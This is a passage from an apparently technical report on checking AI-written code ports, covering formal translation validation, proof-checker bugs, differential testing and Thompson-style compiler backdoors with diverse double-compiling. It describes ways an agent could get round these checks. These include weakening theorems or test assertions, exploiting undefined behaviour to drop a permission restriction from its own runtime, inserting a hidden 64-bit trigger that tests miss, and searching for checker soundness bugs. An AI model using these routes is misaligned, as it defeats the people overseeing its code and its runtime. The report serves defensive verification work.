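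One agent works out which C argument corresponds to which Rust argument and chooses the abstract values. The tool then generates the theorem. Kim and colleagues divided the theorem's proof into a chain of four refinements and proved three of them in advance for all programs, so a second agent only has to prove the fourth, the side-by-side comparison. The second agent is allowed to edit its own proof files but not the theorem, so it can't weaken a theorem that is hard to prove, as the agent in Rinard's Axon sometimes did. Rocq checks the finished proof, and the tool also looks for extra assumptions and unfinished steps.

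If the second agent decides that the theorem is false, it must supply an input on which the two programs differ. R2C2 then runs both programs on that input to see whether they do.

### What happened to 519 translations

Kim and colleagues had a GPT-6 model translate 519 C programs into Rust and ran R2C2 on the results. The programs are small, with 13 lines on average and 154 at most, and nearly all implement standard algorithms.

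| Outcome | Translations |
|---|---|
| Proved correct | 486 |
| Found to be wrong | 3 |
| False alarm | 23 |
| No result | 7 |

One of the three wrong translations fails only on enormous strings. The C program stores the string's length in a 32-bit number, which cannot represent a length above about two billion. For a string of 2³² + 3 characters, it stores 3 and then processes only the first three characters. The Rust version truncates the length in the same way but still goes through the whole string, so it runs off the end of its array and stops with an error. This would be hard to find by testing, because few people would try a string of four billion characters. The other two translations differ from the C only when the computer runs out of memory. The C code receives a null pointer and continues, whereas the Rust code stops. Kim and colleagues say some users might find this difference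 acceptable.

The seven translations without a result used features that R2C2 does not support, mostly records that contain links to other records of the same type. All 23 false alarms came from undefined behaviour, explained later in this section. VERT and RustAssure, two older tools that examine a limited set of runs, produced no valid counterexample for any of the three real errors.

Excluding the seven failures, a translation took 23.3 minutes and cost $2.91 on average. A few hard cases raised these averages, and the medians were 13.0 minutes and $1.09. The most expensive translation, of a program with three nested loops, took more than five and a half hours and cost $44.31. A more capable model was not always worth its price. On seven hard programs, Claude Opus 5.5 took 137 minutes on average and GPT-6.1 Sol took 193, but Opus cost more than twice as much.

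At this price a team could validate every new version of a small program. That matters for an AI system that keeps revising its code, since each revision needs a new proof.

### What people still have to trust

R2C2's trusted base, as mentioned earlier, includes Rocq's proof checker, the semantics of the intermediate language and the compilers on either side of it. People also have to trust:

- **The parser** that reads compiled programs into Rocq.
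- **The library models.** Kim and colleagues wrote models of 103 library functions and built-in operations. They proved that their C specifications match their C models, but simply assumed that the Rust specifications match the real Rust library.
- **The compiler settings.** They switched off some optimisations for the comparison, so a normal release build would contain different code from the code in the proof.

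Someone also has to check that the theorem states the right thing. People chose the inputs on which each pair of programs had to agree, for example only positive numbers, and too narrow a choice leaves real inputs out of the proof. The theorem also includes the first agent's matching of arguments between the two programs. If a function takes a user number and a file number, and the agent matches them the wrong way round, Rocq could accept a valid proof that the new function is correct provided every caller swaps its arguments. Kim and colleagues write that the agents need no trust because Rocq checks their proofs, which is true of the second agent but not entirely of the first.

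When an agent ports its own runtime (the software that runs the agent), it can safely write the port and the proof, but someone else should decide how the arguments of the old and new functions match, what restrictions the proof places on inputs, and how library functions are modeled.

The runtime underneath a verified program can also contain bugs. kirancodes.me's *Who Watches the Watchers* describes tests of lean-zip, a compression program with a proof of correctness in Lean. A malformed 156-byte archive could make Lean's runtime write past the end of a buffer. The tests also found a way to crash lean-zip through its archive parser, which the proof did not cover.

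### The trap of undefined behaviour

In Necula's example, the original loop reads g from memory on every iteration, and the optimised loop reads it once at the start. If the loop runs past the end of the array and overwrites g, the original continues with the new value and the optimised version with the old one, so the two programs produce different results. GCC is still allowed to make the change, and Necula's validator accepts it, because the behaviour of a program that writes outside an array is undefined in C.

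Refinement includes the same permission, as the earlier case of division by zero showed, and it affects even has_duplicate. If the list is too long for the C version's copy to fit on the stack, the C program's behaviour is undefined, so the theorem would hold for that input even if the Rust version deleted the user's files. The Rust version stores its copy elsewhere and may well return the right answer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

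This is a serious gap for a permission check. Suppose the old check reads one entry past the end of its list of allowed commands whenever a command is unusually long. The old program may always have refused such commands because of what happened to be next in memory. A port that allows them all would still pass, because the C source has no defined behaviour to compare it with. An agent trying to remove a restriction from its own runtime could look for an input like this.

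R2C2's 23 false alarms show the opposite problem. In 20 of them, the C program adds to a number that is already as large as its type allows, which is undefined in C. The compiler turned this into an ordinary addition that wraps round to a negative number, a result that the intermediate language does define. The Rust version behaved differently, so R2C2 reported a difference that the C standard permits.

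Kim and colleagues count these as false positives, which is right if the translation is meant to match the C text. A team replacing a live system may disagree, because its users have been relying on the compiled program, and the two compiled programs behave differently on those inputs.

The safest remedy is to prove first that the source never reaches undefined behaviour. Claude's proofs about 123 open-source libraries are a step towards this, since they include proofs of memory safety for compiled code. Another remedy is to prove directly that the target follows the important rules, as in proof-carrying code. Ports from Python or safe Rust are less exposed, because those languages require a program to raise an error on an out-of-range access.

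### Bugs in the proof checkers

In 2026 several people got invalid proofs past small, verified proof checkers. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had thought this "virtually impossible" and argued that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it.

The most relevant bug for R2C2 was in Rocq. In Rocq a proof is a kind of program, and the checker must ensure that every recursive definition eventually stops. A definition that could run forever might "prove" a contradiction, and any statement follows from a contradiction. OSV's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* (2026) describes how this check missed calls between nested definitions that refer to one another. A user could define a number equal to its own successor and then prove anything. Rocq's command for listing a proof's assumptions showed nothing unusual.

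Kim and colleagues used Rocq 9.0, which has this bug. Their search for extra assumptions would not have caught a proof that exploited it. Triggering the bug requires an odd pattern of definitions, so an agent is unlikely to have done so by accident in any of the 486 proofs. Rerunning the proofs in a corrected version would show whether any of them depend on the bug, and would take much less work than finding the proofs did.

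Rocq (2025) had already corrected another error in the same test in version 9.1, and VulnCheck's *Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint Passed as a Higher-Order Argument* describes a further one, which version 9.2 fixed. According to VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking*, the command that lists assumptions can also fail to flag a proof built with a safety check turned off, though Rocq's separate checking program, coqchk, rejects that proof.

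Lean's developers also reported bugs in the summer of 2026. Lean's release notes for 22 July (2026) credit Patrick Hulin, helped by GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding a bug that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted if it ran in the same process as the checker. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs from untrusted sources. Six days later, Lean's next notes (2026) announced a fix for a worse bug, found by Ramana Kumar, that could be exploited even against comparator. Lean's August notes (2026) list another bug that affected comparator.

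Kumar had used his bug to "disprove" the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that Nanoda, an independently written checker for Lean proofs, also accepted the false proof. Lean's developers explain that the proof also exploited a second, unrelated bug in Nanoda. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* adds that the version of Nanoda was a week old, and that a fix for Lean was ready an hour after the report. It calls the problem an error in Lean's implementation, not in its underlying theory.

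A proof checker can accept a false proof even if its core has no bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a nonsensical proof as correct because of an error in a function that cuts up text.

These bugs matter more for deliberate cheating than for honest mistakes. An ordinary error in a proof is very unlikely to match the exact construction that fools the checker, but training could produce a more dangerous agent that searches for anything the checker will accept. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, one party to a bet on whether this will happen argues that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat, and that AI companies have strong financial reasons to use it on theorem proving.

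A second checker still helps a great deal, because an attacker needs a single proof that both wrongly accept. Lean's developers advise people who handle untrusted proofs to keep Nanoda up to date as well. For an AI that rebuilds itself, people should also keep every proof so they can recheck it after each fix to a checker.

### How far this is from a whole agent runtime

The largest program that R2C2 has handled is QOI, an image compression library with 312 lines of C. The agent took 12.6 hours to validate the function that reads an image and 7.0 hours to validate the function that writes one. At the same rate, a program of 100,000 lines would need about 260 days of agent time. A company could divide that work among many agents, so time alone would not rule out validating a program of that size.

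Input and output are harder. QOI opens a file, reads it and closes it, and R2C2 records each action as an event in the trace. If the C version reads a file in several pieces and the Rust version reads it all at once, the traces differ and the proof fails, even though both programs end up with the same data. An agent runtime spends most of its time exchanging messages with a model, running commands and writing files, so people would have to resolve many such differences before they could prove a port correct. R2C2 also models only one sequence of instructions at a time, while an agent runtime often has several commands in progress at once.

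Libraries are another obstacle. Each library function that a program calls needs a model, and a runtime may depend on thousands of these functions for encryption, networking and web pages. The old and new languages also often use different libraries. *Validated Code Translation for Projects with External Libraries* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty with encryption keys in a port from Go to Rust. Each library hides the inside of its keys, so a tool cannot compare them field by field and has to convert them using whatever functions the libraries make public.

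R2C2 depends on both languages having compilers that produce LLVM's intermediate language. Much agent software is written in Python or JavaScript, which usually run through an interpreter or a specialised compiler instead. Researchers would therefore also need a common semantics for those languages and Rust.

Current tools could validate the translation of some parts of a runtime. A permission check that takes a command and a list of rules and returns yes or no is about the size of the programs that R2C2 handles in minutes, and it need not read files or use the network. seL4 shows that researchers can validate a complete piece of critical software if its developers keep it small. To get a proof for an agent, an engineer could move the permission check and the log into a similarly small core before starting the port.

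People who port real projects still check the rest of the software by running it. Zhang and colleagues translated six Go projects into Rust and checked whether each translated function gave the same outputs as the original on the projects' test inputs.

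## Testing the old and new versions against each other

In differential testing, engineers give two implementations the same inputs and look for different outputs. In a port, the old version supplies the expected answers, so nobody has to write a specification or a formal semantics. The method also works on programs far too large for current proof tools, but it covers only the inputs that somebody tried.

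### How Csmith finds compiler bugs

Compilers are a good trial of the method, because many teams have written C compilers to the same standard. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested 11 of them with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each test has four steps:

1. Csmith builds a program piece by piece, choosing at random among the kinds of code that C allows at that point, such as a loop or an assignment.
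2. It checks each new piece and discards any that could give the program more than one meaning.
3. Several compilers translate the program, and a script runs each result. The program ends by printing a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its global variables.
4. The script compares the checksums. If one compiler's checksum differs from the rest, that compiler is the suspect.

The second step takes most of the effort. The C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and another 52 cases in which a compiler may choose between options. If a test program depended on any of these, its compiled versions could print different checksums even if both compilers were correct. Csmith avoids them by analysing the code as it writes it and by adding run-time checks, for example around arithmetic that might overflow.

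In three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. The version of GCC that came with one release of Ubuntu Linux compiled a simple comparison incorrectly, so the resulting program treated 1 as greater than 255.

The team also spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, the verified compiler described earlier. They found six wrong-code bugs in its front end, which the proof did not cover. Two more bugs came from the formal semantics of PowerPC code, which set no limit on a number that has to fit into 16 bits. CompCert's developers had expected the assembler to catch numbers that were too large, and it did. Csmith found none of the optimiser bugs that it had found in every other compiler. This is strong evidence for the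 value of the proof, since the bugs it did find were in the parts that Leroy had listed as still needing trust. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to some of the front-end code.

### Testing a translator against itself

Csmith needs several compilers to compare. Le, Afshari and Su (2014), in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, found a way to test a compiler that has no rival. They run a program P on a set of inputs I and record which lines never execute. Then they delete some of those lines at random to make a variant, Q. For every input i in I,

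Q(i) = P(i)

P and Q must agree on every input in I, though they may differ on other inputs. If their compiled versions give different outputs for any input in I, the compiler has a bug.

Deleting code that never runs can expose compiler bugs because a compiler has to produce correct code for every possible input, so it analyses the unused lines too. In one case the deletions made a function short enough for LLVM's C compiler to copy it into the place that called it. Two optimisations then interacted badly, and the compiler left out instructions that the program needed. In 11 months the method produced 147 confirmed bug reports for GCC and LLVM, most of them for cases where the compiler generated incorrect code. Le and colleagues found a few problems in CompCert's front end but none in its verified parts. *Compiler Optimization Testing Based on Optimization-Guided Equivalence Transformations*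 (2025) develops the approach further by targeting the optimisers, which earlier studies had found to be the most error-prone part of both GCC and LLVM.

Engineers could test a language model in the same way, by having it translate two equivalent versions of a program and comparing the results. Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues ran a related experiment in *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2026). They made 51 kinds of change that should not affect what C code does, such as renaming variables or replacing one type of loop with another, and asked GPT-4o mini to translate the altered code into Rust. Most changes had little effect on how often the model succeeded. The main exception was moving blocks of code into separate functions, which made translation harder.

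### Checking translations written by AI

When the two programs are in different languages, a tool has to convert values between them before it can compare their outputs. *Towards Translating Real-World Code with LLMs* (Eniser, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes such a tool, Fluorine, for translations from C and Go into Rust. Once a language model's translation compiles, Fluorine runs both programs on random inputs (fuzzing) and compares the results. If they differ, the model tries again. If Fluorine finds no difference before a time limit, it accepts the translation. Asking for a new translation worked better than showing the model the input on which its translation had failed. Weiss and colleagues used a similar loop of translating and testing.

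*RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) replaces concrete inputs with symbols. It runs a function on an unknown value x and records a formula for each output, such as x + 40. If the C and Rust formulas match, the two functions agree on every input that takes the same path through the code. One symbolic run can therefore replace a huge number of ordinary tests. But the tool has a time limit and does not reach every path. Depending on the project and the model, it executed between 72% and 96% of the instructions in the Rust code.

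One of the bugs RustAssure found was in a function that reads a character from text. If the text is invalid, the C version returns −1 and stores the first byte. GPT-4o's translation stored a half-decoded value instead. The library's own tests missed this because, for invalid text, they checked only that the function returned −1. Across the two projects where Bai and Palit tried the original tests, those tests detected only one of the bugs RustAssure had found.

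*VERT* (Yang, Takashima and colleagues, 2024) compares the model's translation with a second one made by fixed rules. The second translation goes through WebAssembly, a low-level format that most languages can compile to, and produces Rust that is almost unreadable but should be faithful. VERT then runs up to three checks. The first uses random inputs. The second, a bounded check, considers all inputs up to a certain size at once but follows each loop for only a fixed number of turns. The third, the full check, also shows that no loop can run longer than that.

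| Study | Translator | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eniser and colleagues | Five models | 408 code samples from seven projects, up to 598 lines each | No mismatch found for 47.3% with the best model |
| Weiss and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 50 C files with 76 functions | Success within five runs for 69% of files, or 79% when the model could repair its errors |
| Bai and Palit | GPT-4o | 176 functions from five C projects | 158 functions compiled, and 72% of the output values compared were equivalent |
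| Yang and colleagues, VERT | Claude 2 | 1,394 short programs in C, C++ and Go | About half passed random tests, 42% passed the bounded check and 43 programs passed the full check |

These success rates are out of date, since Kim and colleagues proved over 90% of a GPT-6 model's translations correct. The limits of the checks are less dated. Very few programs passed VERT's full check, largely because it has to unroll every loop, and most programs loop over their input. Test tools can also fail, as when Bai and Palit found that only 10 of 31 translations passed Fluorine's fuzzing because the fuzzer kept crashing, while RustAssure judged 25 of the same 31 equivalent. A failed test may therefore be due to the test tool rather than the translation.

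### What a clean run shows

Suppose two versions disagree on a fraction p of inputs, and an engineer draws n inputs independently. The chance of seeing no mismatch is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% confidence limit, the engineer finds the disagreement rate p at which n tests would have only a 5% chance of showing no disagreements. This is very close to 3/n, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. After 3,000 tests with no disagreements, she can be 95% confident that the versions disagree on fewer than 0.1% of inputs. An agent that handles a million requests a day could still behave differently on almost 1,000 of them.

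Such a test can easily miss rare behaviour. If one input in a million triggers the behaviour, the chance that 3,000 tests include one of those inputs is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.3%.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the mismatch rate (95% confidence) | Chance of having seen a one-in-a-million behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 9.5% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 95% |

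*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) applied this reasoning to aircraft and nuclear plants. If a system must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, engineers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure, even with 10,000 copies running at once.

The number of tests that is practical depends largely on how much time and money each one takes. If a permission check takes a millionth of a second, an engineer can run three billion tests in under an hour and lower the limit to one in a billion. A complete agent task, with a model call at every step, may take minutes and cost real money, so a few thousand tests may be all a company will pay for. The same arithmetic limits what people can learn from samples of a model's answers before and after a move to new hardware.

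These limits apply only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. A random string is almost never a valid command, so testing two permission checks on a billion random strings would mostly compare how they reject invalid input. Recorded requests from real users are a better source, but they underrepresent attacks, because attackers look for inputs that nobody has tried.

Measuring how much of the code the tests execute does not solve the problem either, because a line of code can fail for only a few values. When the Csmith team added random programs to the existing tests for GCC and LLVM, the share of code executed hardly rose, yet those programs revealed hundreds of bugs.

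### Tests that the translator can see

The formula assumes that the new version is finished before anyone draws the test inputs. If the translator has already seen them, passing every test shows very little. In the extreme case, a port could store the right answers to 3,000 known tests and be wrong on every other input.

Real agents show a milder version of this. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents port six interpreters, which are programs that run code in languages such as JavaScript. The originals had 6,000 to 23,000 lines of C. The agents worked for 28 to 90 hours on each port and needed one to 11 short interventions from a person. All six ports passed every test the agents had been given, but they passed 62% to 92% of separate tests that the agents never saw.

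The agents could have produced this gap without cheating, and other agents checked their work for cheating. The agents repaired the code until the supplied tests passed and then stopped, so features that those tests exercised lightly or not at all received less repair. A company that had looked only at the supplied tests would have put the success rate at 100%.

Letting a model retry until a translation passes also weakens the evidence, even with new inputs each time. VERT allows up to 20 attempts. If each of 20 faulty translations has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An engineer can correct for this by testing the accepted version once more on fresh inputs and rejecting it if it fails.

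A deceptive language model could also translate Csmith's programs carefully and treat other code differently. Csmith's programs are easy to recognise. In 2011 they contained no text strings or decimal fractions, and each one ended by printing a checksum. The model could instead write a port that misbehaves only when a particular 64-bit number appears in the input. There are about 18 billion billion such numbers, so random testing would almost certainly miss the trigger, even if the testers kept their inputs secret. Secret inputs stop a translator from fitting a port to the tests, but finding a hidden trigger requires a proof or an examination of the code.

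### Separately written programs can fail together

Differential testing misses any fault that both versions share. This is often acceptable when engineers compare a port with its original, since the port is supposed to match. It is a bigger problem when they compare two new programs, such as ports written by two different models, and treat agreement as a sign that both are right.

Engineers of safety-critical systems once hoped to rely on this kind of agreement. In N-version programming, separate teams write several programs from one specification, and the system follows the majority. The method is much more reliable than a single program if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

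Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were instructed not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

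Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight versions failed at once. With independent failures, eight would fail together only about once in five billion tests, even if every version failed on 1% of inputs, which is worse than any of them did.

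Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately still make mistakes in the same places. They asked the students which parts had been most difficult and got surprisingly similar answers. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

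Results with compilers were better. The Csmith team never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer to a test. They think this is because most compiler bugs are in code that works on a compiler's internal representation of the program, and these representations differ widely between compilers. Whether two programs fail independently therefore seems to depend on how differently they work inside, which having separate authors does not guarantee.

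Butler and Finelli show how much the benefit of voting depends on the versions failing independently. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. If they always fail on the same inputs, voting is no better than using a single version. To find out which case is closer to the truth, engineers would have to measure extremely rare joint failures, which takes the same impossible amount of testing as before.

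Two versions can still be useful if the system does something safe when they disagree. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red whenever its two programs gave different results. An agent could run its old and new permission checks side by side and refuse any action that either one rejects. This protects against mistakes in the new check that the old one doesn't share, but it also causes some unnecessary refusals.

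### Different models make some of the same mistakes

Writing several versions of a program used to be too expensive for most projects. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that cheap AI-written code has led people to experiment with it again. A team could ask models from different companies to each write a port and then compare the ports, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes.

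Bai and Palit's list of bugs suggests that different models often make the same mistakes when translating C to Rust. Six of the 13 bugs appeared in translations by more than one model, and three of those six appeared in translations by both an OpenAI model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one of those three, the C code used a "switch" statement, which continues from one case into the next unless the programmer adds a statement such as "break". Rust's nearest equivalent, "match", runs only one case. GPT-4o and Claude both replaced "switch" with "match" without allowing for this difference, so both translations failed to finish the last field of a file.

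Weiss and colleagues ran three models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and Microsoft's Phi-4, 20 times each on every file. The best model alone successfully translated 44 of the 50 files, and adding the other two raised the total to only 46. This is weaker evidence of shared errors, because two models can fail on the same file in different ways. Some of the overlap in failures may also be due to the fuzzer, which nearly always failed on two of the files.

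Both studies are small and used models that are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes aren't necessarily independent. Knight and Leveson's programs were very reliable and still failed on the same inputs. A strong model's remaining errors may be concentrated in the hardest parts of a program, where other strong models are likely to make errors too.

### When one model writes both the port and its tests

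Tests written by the model that wrote the port, or by another copy of it, are the least independent check of the port because they may repeat its mistakes. For example, a model might overlook that a C switch case without a `break` continues into the next case, and write a port with that mistake. If it then uses the C code to work out the expected test results, it may overlook the same thing and record a wrong answer as the expected one. The port would then pass, and the tests would wrongly appear to show that it is correct.

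Suppose, for illustration, that one port in ten contains a serious misunderstanding, and that independently written tests would catch nine out of ten of these. One port in 100 would then go through with an undetected fault. If the tests contain the same misunderstanding half the time, the figure rises to 5.5 in 100, and adding more tests by the same author will not bring it down much.

The simplest protection is to get every expected answer by running the old program. The model's misunderstanding can't affect those answers, but it can still affect the choice of inputs, since a model that missed a special case is unlikely to test it. Bai and Palit mention a system called LAC2R in which language models write both the Rust code and the test inputs, so its tests could miss such cases even though it compares the port with the original. Recorded requests, a fuzzer and test inputs written by other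 people would each add cases that the model missed.

An agent with access to the test files can also make a failing test pass by changing what the test checks, as happened in Anthropic's Messages API migration, where assertions were weakened. Engineers should therefore record the old program's outputs before the port begins and store them where the agent can't edit them. They should also keep a working copy of the old program to run on new inputs after the port.

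## Detecting a translator that tampers with its own rebuild

An engineer who has read and tested every line of a port still runs a file that a compiler produced from those lines. If the compiler adds its own code, that code runs without anyone having read it. Building a new compiler from clean source may not help, because the old compiler usually has to build the new one.

### Thompson's self-copying backdoor

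In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed how an attacker could exploit this, using the Unix C compiler as his example. The compiler was written in C, so each version compiled the next.

The attack works because a compiler's binary, the file of machine instructions that people run, can contain information that is missing from its source. Thompson gives a harmless example. C programmers write `\v` for the vertical tab, character number 11. To add this symbol to the language, somebody writes the number 11 into the compiler's source and compiles it. They can then replace the number in the source with `\v`, because the new binary already translates `\v` as 11. The source now defines `\v` as `\v`. The number is now only in the binary, and each later version of the compiler gets it from the binary that compiled it.

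A backdoor can survive in the same way:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a second password that the attacker knows.
2. The attacker adds another change, so that whenever the compiler compiles its own source, it inserts both changes.
3. The attacker compiles this source, installs the binary and restores the original source.

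Anyone who later rebuilds the compiler from the clean source gets the tampered compiler again, and anyone who rebuilds the login program gets one that accepts the extra password.

A compiler needs very little code to tamper with its own rebuild. Russ Cox's blog post *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (research!rsc, 2023) describes how he asked Ken Thompson for the original program and ran it on a simulator. The program has 99 lines, plus a 20-line script. The clean compiler was 10,724 bytes and the tampered one 12,918. When Cox used the tampered compiler to build the clean source, the result was again 12,918 bytes.

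In the 1970s, Thompson let another group at Bell Labs copy the tampered compiler. Because of a bug in his code, the compiler grew slightly each time it compiled itself. The group noticed and eventually broke the copying mechanism, but Thompson says they never found out what it was. Criminals have also attacked compilers. An NYU page mentions a worm, identified in 2009, that made the Delphi compiler inject code into the programs it compiled.

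### Why the bootstrap test misses it

The attacker has removed the backdoor from the source, so reviewers cannot find it there. They could find it by reading the binary, but a large compiler has too much machine code for people to review after every release.

Many compiler developers also run a bootstrap test. The compiler builds its own source, the result builds the same source again, and the developers check that successive generations are identical. Let c(s, b) be the binary that compiler b produces from source s. An honest binary G passes the test because

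c(s, G) = G

The test catches many accidental errors, since a compiler that mistranslates itself often changes from one generation to the next. But Thompson's tampered binary, X, also reproduces itself from the clean source:

c(s, X) = X

Both binaries pass the test, so it cannot distinguish them. Cox's first two tampered builds differed by six bytes, only because the compiler had stored the source file's name in its output. After one more round, they were identical. The Bell Labs version would have failed the test because of a bug that an attacker could fix.

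### Diverse double-compiling

The solution is to start from a compiler that was not built using the suspect one. Henry Spencer suggested this in a short post in 1998, and Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out the details, proved that the method works and tested it on real compilers. The method requires the suspect binary, its source s and an unrelated compiler, T.

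| Step | Result if the suspect is honest | Result if the suspect is tampered |
|---|---|---|
| Build s with the suspect | G, same as the suspect | X, same as the suspect |
| Build s with T | A new compiler, N | The same N |
| Build s with N | G | G |
| Compare that result with the suspect, bit by bit | Identical | Different |

The first step is a bootstrap test, and Wheeler includes it mainly to confirm that the team can reproduce the suspect at all.

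N's machine code will be very different from the suspect's, because T generates different instructions and may even target a different type of processor. But if the suspect has not been tampered with, it comes from the same source as N, so the two should do the same thing. For example, two C compilers will turn a program that prints 2 + 2 into different instructions, but both versions will print 4. Here the program is a compiler and its output is a binary, so when N compiles s, the result should be identical to G.

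If the comparison succeeds, the proof is short:

1. T translates s correctly, so N behaves as s specifies.
2. s specifies a correct compiler, so N also translates s correctly. The binary it produces therefore corresponds to s.
3. The suspect is identical to that binary, so the suspect corresponds to s as well.

If an older compiler with different source built the suspect, T first compiles that older compiler's source, and the rest of the argument is the same.

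### What the method assumes

The main assumption is that T compiles s correctly. T can be slow and buggy, and it can even contain a backdoor, provided none of this affects how it compiles s. The people doing the check choose T, and they can do so after the attacker has finished. Wheeler suggests using a compiler from before the suspect existed, or one that its owners have kept secret. To escape several checks that use different compilers, an attacker must have tampered with all of those compilers in a matching way.

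The computer that runs the check and the program that compares the files must also be trustworthy, because an agent that administers the machine could report a match even when the files differ.

Builds should also be deterministic, meaning that the same source and settings always give the same bits. Otherwise, an honest compiler whose output depends on the time of day, or on which parallel task finishes first, will usually fail the comparison and raise a false alarm. Nondeterminism doesn't let a tampered compiler through, because the proof above doesn't assume deterministic builds.

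A match also does not show that the source is safe. Wheeler describes a "pop-up" attack in which someone adds a backdoor to the source of version 2 and removes it from the source of version 3. Version 2 inserts the backdoor when it builds version 3, so people who read only the source of versions 1 and 3 won't find it. A system that rebuilds itself every day would give an attacker many opportunities to do this. People would have to read every change to the source, or run the check with an outside compiler on every version before that version builds the next.

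### Wheeler's results

Wheeler tried the method on four compilers. Two were Lisp compilers from Wolfgang Goerigk, who had written one of them to contain a backdoor like Thompson's.

| Suspect | Second compiler | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny C Compiler 0.9.22 | GCC | Identical after small changes to the source |
| Honest Lisp compiler | GNU Clisp | Identical |
| Tampered Lisp compiler | GNU Clisp | Different |
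| C compiler of GCC 3.0.4 | Intel C++ Compiler 11.0 | Identical after a repair to the build process |

With the tampered compiler, the differences pointed straight to the attack, since the suspect contained code that looked for a login program.

The two mismatches with honest compilers took much longer to explain. The Tiny C Compiler had a bug in converting certain numbers, and it left two bytes unset when it stored one kind of constant. GCC's build process failed to rebuild one of its libraries, so the final binary mixed the output of two compilers. GCC also stored the name of the build directory in its binary, so Wheeler had to use the same directory name throughout. A mismatch shows that one of the assumptions is false, but it doesn't show which one.

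Wheeler had hoped to check the GCC binary that came with Fedora, a version of Linux, but the project had not recorded enough information for anyone to reproduce it, so he had to build one himself. His result shows that the method works on a large compiler, but it provides no evidence about the copies of GCC that most people were using.

### Reproducible builds and small seeds

For others to be able to check a project's binaries, its builds must be reproducible, meaning that the output depends only on the source, the tools and the recorded settings. Cox lists the current time, the directory and the user's name among the common influences to remove. Several people can then build the same release on separate machines and compare the results. This catches tampering by an attacker who has broken into one build machine, but finding a backdoor in a compiler that all the builders use takes a second,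 unrelated compiler.

The developers of the Go language don't require its compiler to build itself. Version 1.4 was written in C, and anyone can use it to build version 1.5, then use 1.5 to build 1.6, and so on up to the current release. A person who distrusts one C compiler can start the chain with another.

Other projects try to shrink the starting point, or seed, until people can read it. GNU Mes is a small interpreter and C compiler from which developers can build a whole operating system. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* reports that the Mes developers built it on three versions of Linux, with three major versions of GCC, and got identical bits each time. Wheeler considers this only limited evidence, because the three systems shared many components. The developers later got the same result with the Tiny C Compiler, which is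 a more independent check.

In CakeML's case, the seed is the proof assistant that calculated its first binary.

### When an AI writes the port

An agent's runtime is ordinary software, so reproducible builds work for it without modification. Once people have approved the source of a new runtime, they can build it on machines the agent has never had access to and compare the result with the file the agent produced.

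AI may also make diverse double-compiling easier by writing the second compiler. An existing compiler that accepts the suspect compiler's source is often hard to find, but a new one can be slow and only has to compile that one program. Claude Code has already written a verified compiler, Axon, so writing a simple one for a single check is realistic. A different model from the one whose tools are under suspicion should write it.

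Comparing bits fails when the model is the translator. Suppose two unrelated models port the same permission check from Python to Rust. They will choose different names, libraries and data structures, so the files will differ even if both are correct. In Wheeler's method a second round removes such differences, but it cannot do so here because a permission check doesn't produce another copy of itself.

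People therefore have to compare the two ports' behavior, by testing or, for small components, by proof. Testing is a much weaker check than comparing bits, because tests cover only some inputs, while identical files behave identically on every input, including one that triggers a backdoor. The second model is still useful, since a backdoor that only one model inserted will make the ports' outputs differ if a test triggers it. But unrelated models can pick up the same tampering, just as they can make the same mistakes.

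### An agent that passes on a bad habit

Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, asked how Thompson's attack would work on coding agents that rewrite themselves. Their experiment with self-signed certificates, mentioned earlier, used three such agents: the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents. Each agent revised its own instructions or tools after each round of practice tasks, while the weights of the underlying model stayed fixed.

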